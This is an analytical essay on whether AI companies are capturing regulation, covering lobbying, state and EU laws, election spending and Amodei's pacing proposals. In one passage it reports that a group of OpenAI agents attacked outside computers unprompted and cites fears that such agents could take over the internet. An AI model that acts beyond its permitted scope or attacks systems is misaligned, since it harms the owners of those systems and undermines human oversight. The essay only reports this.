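In 17 interviews in early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked how AI companies were influencing US policy. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of them. This means steering what officials talk about and how they think about it, for example by presenting safety and innovation as opposites. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Some interviewees pointed out that companies don't have to change academics' minds, since they can fund those who already agree with them.

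These counts show what a small group of policy specialists had noticed. They are weak evidence of what worked, since most of the group saw no capture yet. Only four thought donations and gifts were important at the time, a finding that soon became outdated. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition, and one of those interviewees thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars.

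*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026 by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection they had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025.

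The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

A sample like this can show which tactics journalists report and which arguments go with them. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. The sample can't show how much capture there is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, although they still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list of tactics includes exaggerating what AI can do, complaining about unfair rules and ignoring existing laws. A company can do all of these without changing any policy, so many of the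 249 instances are at most attempts at capture. Finding out whether the attempts worked requires looking at what happened to particular laws.

### OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha against the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. While other EU institutions were considering rules for these models in 2022, OpenAI told officials that a system like its GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine reported this in 2023 from documents it had obtained. In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

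European start-ups came closer to stopping the rules. In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral, a French company only a few months old, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both argued that the law should regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. The governments also feared that strict rules would hold back European companies trying to catch up with American ones.

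Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of the technology industry, had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently cited him as an example of the revolving door. A third interviewee described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

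The companies got part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal on the EU AI Act kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, but it required the expensive safety work only for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that probably only one or two models had exceeded at the time. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had repeatedly been told that they needed to protect an independent European champion.

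It's hard to call the result regulatory capture. The final EU AI Act was weaker on general-purpose models than the version Parliament voted for in June 2023, but much stricter than the Commission's first draft. Whether it counts as capture depends on which draft one thinks best served the public interest. A high threshold also spares small developers, as people worried about barriers to entry want.

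### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, went further than any later state law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

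The bill divided the industry, and also the scientists:

- OpenAI opposed it, on the grounds that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California.
- Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it too. One of their main complaints was that developers of open-weight models would be responsible for what strangers did with them.
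- The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng were against it, as were several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.
- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. So did Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, the actors' union, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.
- Anthropic asked for changes in July and got many of them. In August, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

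Anthropic, the large developer that ended up closest to supporting the bill, had asked for some of the changes that weakened it. It objected to letting the state punish a company before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new agency to write detailed rules for a young science. Legislators dropped the agency and limited the state's power to sue before a disaster.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give people a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection was nearly the opposite of the claim that the bill would crush start-ups. But he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the kind of local weight Callander describes.

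Under Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, it is easy to show that companies deliberately pushed for the veto. It is much harder to show that they caused it, because respected scientists and members of the governor's own party had also asked for it. People also still disagree about whether the bill would have served the public.

### What the later state laws left out

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him, and in 2025 they recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. Anthropic endorsed it that September. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead, to avoid duplicate rules. Trade associations opposed the bill. (One interviewee had told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, which lets a company sound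 friendly to regulation while its association fights it.)

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendment removed the ban and cut the fines.

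| Bill | Annual outside audits | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed and vetoed in 2024 | Yes, from 2026 | Yes |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Yes, from 2030 | No |
| SB 53, as signed | No | No |
| RAISE Act, early draft of 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, as signed in 2026 | Yes, from 2028 | No |

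None of the laws that governors signed kept the ban on risky releases. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company's product was too dangerous, while the laws that replaced it mostly require a company to publish its own judgement and stick to it. If the ban would have prevented a disaster, removing it was a large loss for the public and a gain for every frontier developer.

There is a respectable case for removing it, though, because nobody could say in advance what an "unreasonable" risk would mean for a model. Amodei's argument against writing rules too early applies here, and the legislators were also bargaining with governors who could veto the whole bill. The audits are better evidence that the industry doesn't always win, since Illinois brought them back after California and New York had dropped them.

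### Overriding the states

A company that faces rules in several states can try to defeat them all at once by persuading Congress to pre-empt them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily partnered with the federal government. It argued that hundreds of different state bills would slow American developers, partly to China's benefit.

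In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed it in the New York Times. He called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt" because AI was changing quickly and Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

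The vote overstates the opposition to the ban. A compromise to shorten it to five years had collapsed just beforehand, and some senators who supported the ban, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted with the majority once they knew they would lose. By November Republicans were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed his executive order against state AI laws.

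The most serious attempt since then offered new federal requirements for AI developers in exchange for pre-empting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft in June 2026. The 269-page draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

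Pre-emption is not necessarily capture. A federal law requiring audits twice a year would be stricter on audits than anything California, New York or Illinois requires. The ten-year ban of 2025 is a better candidate because it would have removed protections without adding any, but it failed, so it was at most an attempt. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, but none had overridden the states. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt since December 2025 and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

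### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, complaining that its rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were eventually delayed by 16 months. The duties on general-purpose models started on time.

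Campaigners see this as capture, and Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. The Commission blamed the delay on late technical standards, and it would have been unfair to make a small company comply with a standard that didn't exist. But one person Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down the standards bodies. If so, the industry helped create the excuse for the delay. This is only one person's suspicion, and the standards committee's minutes and drafts would be better evidence than the public statements of the companies or the Commission.

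### What companies spend on lobbying

In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120%, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

OpenAI increased its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic spent $720,000 in 2024, and by 2025 each company was spending about $3 million a year. Meta spent about $26 million that year. Campaign groups estimated the technology industry's total budget for lobbying in Brussels at €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier.

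These totals include lobbying on every subject, and much of Meta's probably concerned social media and competition law. They also don't show what a company asked for, so a dollar Anthropic spends supporting a safety law counts the same as a dollar another company spends trying to block it. Public statements don't reliably show this either, because some companies ask for different things in public and in private, according to reports that Wei and colleagues cite.

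### Rival funds in the 2026 elections

Election spending is easier to interpret because the donors openly took opposite sides. They used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, its supporters believe that regulation helps China and protects incumbents, so they cite regulatory capture as a reason to oppose rules.

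Public First launched a few months later to counter it. Its supporters think advanced AI could be catastrophic and that frontier developers need binding rules soon. Gage puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First's affiliated nonprofit at $40 million. Anthropic said the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

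The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. Leading the Future succeeded if it aimed to punish a legislator for regulating AI, but not if it aimed to elect someone friendlier to the industry, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

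After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) explains in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats, where a donation can buy or reward loyalty and improve a group's record of picking winners. Leading the Future entered three competitive races in November and lost them all, Gage reports. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

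Most of Public First's Republicans lost as well, but its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and will go to Congress. By Gage's count, groups that wanted more safety rules or less industry power spent $44.4 million, and those that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. Some of the $44.4 million came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors rather than AI companies or their staff. Even so, these elections don't fit well with the idea of a united industry buying its way out of regulation.

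The results don't prove that voters punished the industry's candidates for their views on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so almost any group that backed Republicans in close races did badly. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Headlines about wasted technology money can also mislead. White counted $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

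Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, and the industry's unpopularity seems to have kept it from gaining as much power from its growth as Callander's theory predicts. But money can also work by frightening people. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores and quietly dropped a bill would not appear in any of these figures, and Leading the Future still has more than $20 million. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible.

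## Are leading AI companies asking for rules that would shut out rivals?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the leading AI developers slow down together. Several competitors agreed within hours. Critics on the right and the left replied that the companies wanted rules to protect their own position. The critics had grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public.

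### The September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside computers without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

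His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this whatever the others did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
- Democratic governments would try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

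The second step may break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the US government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions". He was asking for some government protection from legal risk, which is a milder request than asking Congress to suspend antitrust law.

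According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours. Altman also committed OpenAI to hosting evaluators. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dissented (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised four layers of controls on frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier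 AI Safety* calls the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Nobody could enforce the accord, so it didn't shut out any rival. If it served the companies at the public's expense, it did so by taking the place of a law. The White House was considering giving it legal force, in which case it would matter a great deal who had to comply and who could audit them. Signing it reveals little about what a company wants, because both Anthropic, which had been asking for stricter rules, and Meta, which had fought them, signed.

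### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation. Parekh reports that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that federal law would set a minimum which states could exceed. It has five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
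- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, or training and use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require what Anthropic had already promised in September.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
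- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic also took steps on its own, which Amodei called experiments. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to research more capable ones. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

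The essay met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", in the words of Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### A cartel, or authors of their own rules

David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", had answered the September essay by challenging companies that think they are moving too fast to slow down, which he said they could do without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). If they insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability rather than an approval system to discipline the companies, so that they would pay for the harm their products do. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up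 to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that will slow down only if its rivals have to do the same is also asking to keep its lead. But the same condition makes sense for an honest company, because if it slows down alone, its customers may go to a less careful competitor, leaving the public no safer.

The columnist Erick Erickson made the fullest economic argument in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He thinks the companies want to form a cartel with the government's involvement. Suppose two developers with equal sales each spend $10 billion a year on better models to win customers from each other. If both succeed equally, neither gains any customers, and the public gets the better models. If they agree to build new models half as often, each saves $5 billion a year and keeps its customers, who wait twice as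 long for every improvement. Both companies gain from such an agreement whether or not the models are dangerous, so the gain alone can't show whether they are sincere about the danger.

Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who has long written about big companies that profit from regulation, considers the word "capture" too kind, because a company captures a regulator that somebody else set up to restrain it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), he calls big business the "father of the regulations". He is partly right, since California's SB 53 mostly turned frameworks that the companies had already written into legal duties. A company that writes a rule can match it to what it already does, so that only its rivals have to change. Who wrote a rule doesn't settle whether the public loses, though, as the toy safety law suggests.

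Eric Miller, an adviser on technology and regulation, made the case for small companies in the Washington Examiner in July, before either of the pacing essays. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), he argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a ten-person start-up couldn't staff a complicated compliance programme, and that limits on open models would push their users to pay companies like Anthropic instead.

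### Critics who want stricter rules

Some of Amodei's critics want more regulation than he does, or at least want somebody else to design it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that they would make its competitors adopt tests and audits it already has. He would rather the government enforced existing law, and cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, on how much more that agency could do.

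Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it and they fear the fines. He also asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, since he keeps seeing the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much will probably depend on money from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

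Research on revolving doors supports part of this worry. Patent examiners were generous to the firms that later hired them, and outsiders have just as much trouble seeing an embedded evaluator's work. METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as an example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. That eases the concern about AI companies paying evaluators' salaries, but not the concern about companies later offering them jobs. Sacks also called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

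The November outline addresses only the complaint about enforcement, because a law would require every covered company to admit evaluators. Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen would still apply if a company could choose its own evaluators or end their contract after a bad report.

### Who would pay and who would be exempt

The weakest argument against these rules is that they would crush start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies that produce frontier systems, and the November outline targets that group. The FRONTIER Act in the House also varies its duties by developer size. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

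An approval process based on model size would cover only models above the threshold, so Miller's ten-person start-up would be exempt unless it managed to train one of the most capable models in the world. Erickson has this backwards in writing that under such a process "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not".

Embedded evaluators wouldn't cost enough to keep out a serious challenger either. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each, the figure Karpf mentions, would cost $4 million a year. That is 0.4% of the $1 billion research budget at which Anthropic's June proposal would start to apply.

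Other large companies have the most to fear. A company with weaker safety practices than Anthropic's would have to spend more to reach the required standard, and might have to hold back a model in the meantime. Erickson names Meta as the most exposed because of its open models. He has a point, since a safety test would be harder for open models to pass even if nobody intended that. But Meta can afford lawyers and evaluators, so the usual argument that fixed costs hurt small firms doesn't apply to it much.

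### What a joint slowdown does to a lead

Erickson says that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that this gap will disappear on its own unless Washington preserves it. Whether a waiting period would preserve it depends on a definition. Suppose the leader finishes a new model four months before a rival finishes an equally good one. The waiting period is 75 days, or about two and a half months.

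| Rule | Leader can use its model for research | Rival can use its model for research | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Every new model from a covered company has to wait | Month 2.5 | Month 6.5 | 4 months |
| Only models that advance the frontier have to wait | Month 2.5 | Month 4 | 1.5 months |

The leader keeps its whole lead if everyone has to wait, but loses more than half of it if only record-breaking models do, because by month 4 the rival's model no longer breaks any record. The wording in Amodei's outline, a model "with significantly greater capabilities", could mean greater than the same company's last model or greater than anyone's. Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If Congress copied that wording, the speed limit would burden whoever was ahead, so an incumbent that only wanted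 to stay ahead would have little reason to ask for it.

The fifth principle is more ambiguous. A limit on capability lets other companies catch up while the leader is held back. But the first company to show that its safety has improved may exceed the limit alone, and Anthropic presumably expects to be good at showing this.

Amodei's September essay helps the critics' case by saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant that no company would lose ground by being careful. But that also means the companies would stay in their present order, and customers hoping for a cheaper rival to catch up would lose out.

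The timing is also consistent with either safety concerns or self-interest. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But Anthropic was also behind OpenAI then, and a pause would have preserved OpenAI's lead. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He incorporated xAI the same month, and it stood to gain if the others stopped. The companies behind the 2026 endorsements held very different positions in the race, so they can't all have expected to gain on one another, although they could all save money if the race slowed down.

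### Antitrust law and arguments from safety

American courts have been unwilling to let competitors limit competition for the sake of safety. An association of engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

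In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American car manufacturers and their trade association of having agreed since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was true, an agreement that could pass for responsible cooperation had kept the air dirtier. AI companies that coordinated on "pace" could likewise end up postponing expensive safety work together.

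So Amodei had a legal reason to want the government involved, and Sacks and Erickson had reason to worry about its involvement. Congress has long allowed limited cooperation between competitors in emergencies. In 2020 a federal agency used a defence law to let medical suppliers coordinate the distribution of masks and other equipment during the pandemic, under official supervision and with some protection from antitrust suits. A similar arrangement for AI could let companies discuss tests and waiting periods but forbid them to discuss prices or customers. An exemption for any agreement the companies described as a safety measure would be much closer to the cartel Erickson fears.

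Product liability, the alternative that Sacks and Erickson prefer, also has problems. Erickson argues that an audit costs a large company and a start-up about the same, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. That seems right for ordinary harms, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a start-up worth $2 billion caused $200 billion of damage, its victims would get at most 1% of their losses. Liability also comes after the harm, and a lawsuit that a large company would easily survive can bankrupt a small one. Europe will soon provide some evidence. Constantin notes that its strict rules on product liability start on 9 December 2026.

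### How much Anthropic has given up

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The steps it announced in November are easier to check than that claim. They apply only to Anthropic, so they can't shut out rivals, and they partly meet Sacks's challenge to slow down without permission. If the company gives up a lot by taking them, they are good evidence that it is sincere.

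They seem to have disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat, but they do little for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that a six-week delay in the main training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. A 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would postpone it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both analyses use the same model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

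Six weeks could still matter commercially because, as Amodei points out, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose a lot of business in that time even if the public became little or no safer. Outsiders can't easily tell, since only Anthropic knows whether the next training run would have been ready in November.

Häggström, who wants the race stopped altogether, compares Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators, and thinks the speed limit is a good idea but should last longer. Both criticise Amodei for asking too little, which counts against the idea that only a company hoping for rents would want such rules. Their criticism doesn't explain why Anthropic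 didn't ask for more. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build AI first and that people would miss its benefits. A pause would also do more damage to Anthropic's business than anything in his outline.

### Shareholders

According to Erickson, Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. By September 2026 it had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was claiming a potential market of about $30 trillion a year. Karpf concluded that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The company sold its shares in November at $83 each.

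The public offering gives the company's leaders a stronger reason to care about profits and the share price, but we can't tell from that which rules they would want. Warnings about a product's dangers could frighten investors or persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Erickson cites a CNBC report that the company would list a backlash against AI among the risks to its business, and a moderate law might calm that backlash.

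The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the November essay is thin evidence that investors expected the rules to protect the company. The shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, and a critic could argue that they should have fallen if investors had expected the company to lose its lead under the plan. But the rise implies a close of about $91.50 the trading day before, and the shares had been below $83 the previous week, so they had already gained more than 10% before anyone read the essay.

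### The opponents' interests

People who accuse a company of capture may also have money at stake. Some supporters of regulation call using the accusation to block rules "reverse regulatory capture". The New York Times reported in 2025 that Sacks, a venture capitalist, had kept at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI while he worked in the White House. He denied any conflict of interest. Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy them more slowly if they trained fewer models. The investors behind Leading the Future own shares in AI companies that state rules might restrain.

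OpenAI has had interests on both sides. Altman endorsed the slowdown, but his company had worked against state laws and its president helped to pay for Leading the Future, while Anthropic funded the opposing network. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong. Sacks's question about why a worried company doesn't simply slow down would be just as good if someone with no stake in the matter had asked it.

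### Evidence of intent

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is no capture yet, because Congress has passed none of Amodei's proposals and policy hasn't shifted. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to influence policy, but people dispute whether they meant to harm competitors or the public.

Erickson cites a network of donors as evidence of intent. He notes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and fund groups that campaign on AI safety, and concludes that the company's owners fund the movement that demands its regulation. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, not Moskovitz as Erickson claims, though Moskovitz did invest in it. The connections are real and worth knowing about when one of these groups advises a government.

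They don't show a plan to profit, because both men were paying for work on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed. Tallinn helped found a research centre on such risks at Cambridge in 2012. Some of the campaigners also want to stop the kind of development that Anthropic's value depends on. Erickson also hints that somebody arranged the publicity around Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". His evidence is that a newspaper had the story 18 minutes before Coxon posted it, and that people with links to the same donors spread it. But Coxon could easily have called a journalist himself.

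The companies' leaders warned about AI before they could profit from doing so. Amodei co-wrote a 2016 paper on accidents with AI, five years before Anthropic began. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it. These early warnings make it unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell a law, but they are weaker evidence about the particular rules the leaders now support. Trent calls Anthropic's warnings "the product," and the company has presented itself as the safety company from the start.

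Amodei's wish to let states go further than federal law is stronger evidence that Anthropic isn't just seeking rules that suit itself. Relief from state laws is one of the main things a large company can gain from a federal law, and OpenAI asked for it in 2025, so a company drafting a law purely for its own convenience would be unlikely to leave it out. Amodei's support for tighter controls on chip exports points the other way, because whatever else those controls achieve, they hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, the Chinese developers.

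Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents, which revealed why Philip Morris wanted regulation. Nobody has published comparable records of how Anthropic or OpenAI chose these proposals. Drafts and lobbying letters would be the next best evidence, particularly any about which models have to wait 60 days and who can choose the evaluators.

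## Political fights over who gains and who pays

Many groups besides AI companies have money at stake in AI rules. Publishers want payment for the text that trained the models, doctors and lawyers want a say in which tasks software may do, and towns want a say in where data centres go. Some critics conclude that the original purpose of a safety law hardly matters, because politicians will turn it into a fight over transfers of money or advantages from one group to another. If they are right, the public can lose from regulation even when no AI company has captured it.

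### What it costs to fight over a prize

Suppose a government will give an exclusive licence worth $100 million to one of several groups. The licence itself only moves money from customers to the winner, apart from the sales lost to higher prices. But the groups also hire lobbyists and lawyers to compete for it, and those people could have been producing something useful. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that this effort is a further loss to society. He compared it to theft, in which the stolen money still exists but the thieves have wasted their working hours. Economists now call such spending rent-seeking.

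Tullock later modelled the contest as a kind of lottery, which Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, set out step by step. If a group spends x and its rivals together spend y, its chance of winning is x/(x + y). For a prize worth V, its expected gain is

V × x/(x + y) − x

The group keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. If n equal groups all reason this way, y equals (n − 1)x and each group spends V(n − 1)/n². Their total spending is therefore

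V × (n − 1)/n

Two groups competing for $100 million would each spend $25 million, together using up half the value of the prize. Ten groups would each spend $9 million, or $90 million in total, and each would come out only $1 million ahead on average. Since the spending produces nothing in this model, the contest is negative-sum.

Actual spending seems to be much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, which is very little for companies with so much at stake. Tullock noticed the same puzzle in other industries and offered two explanations.

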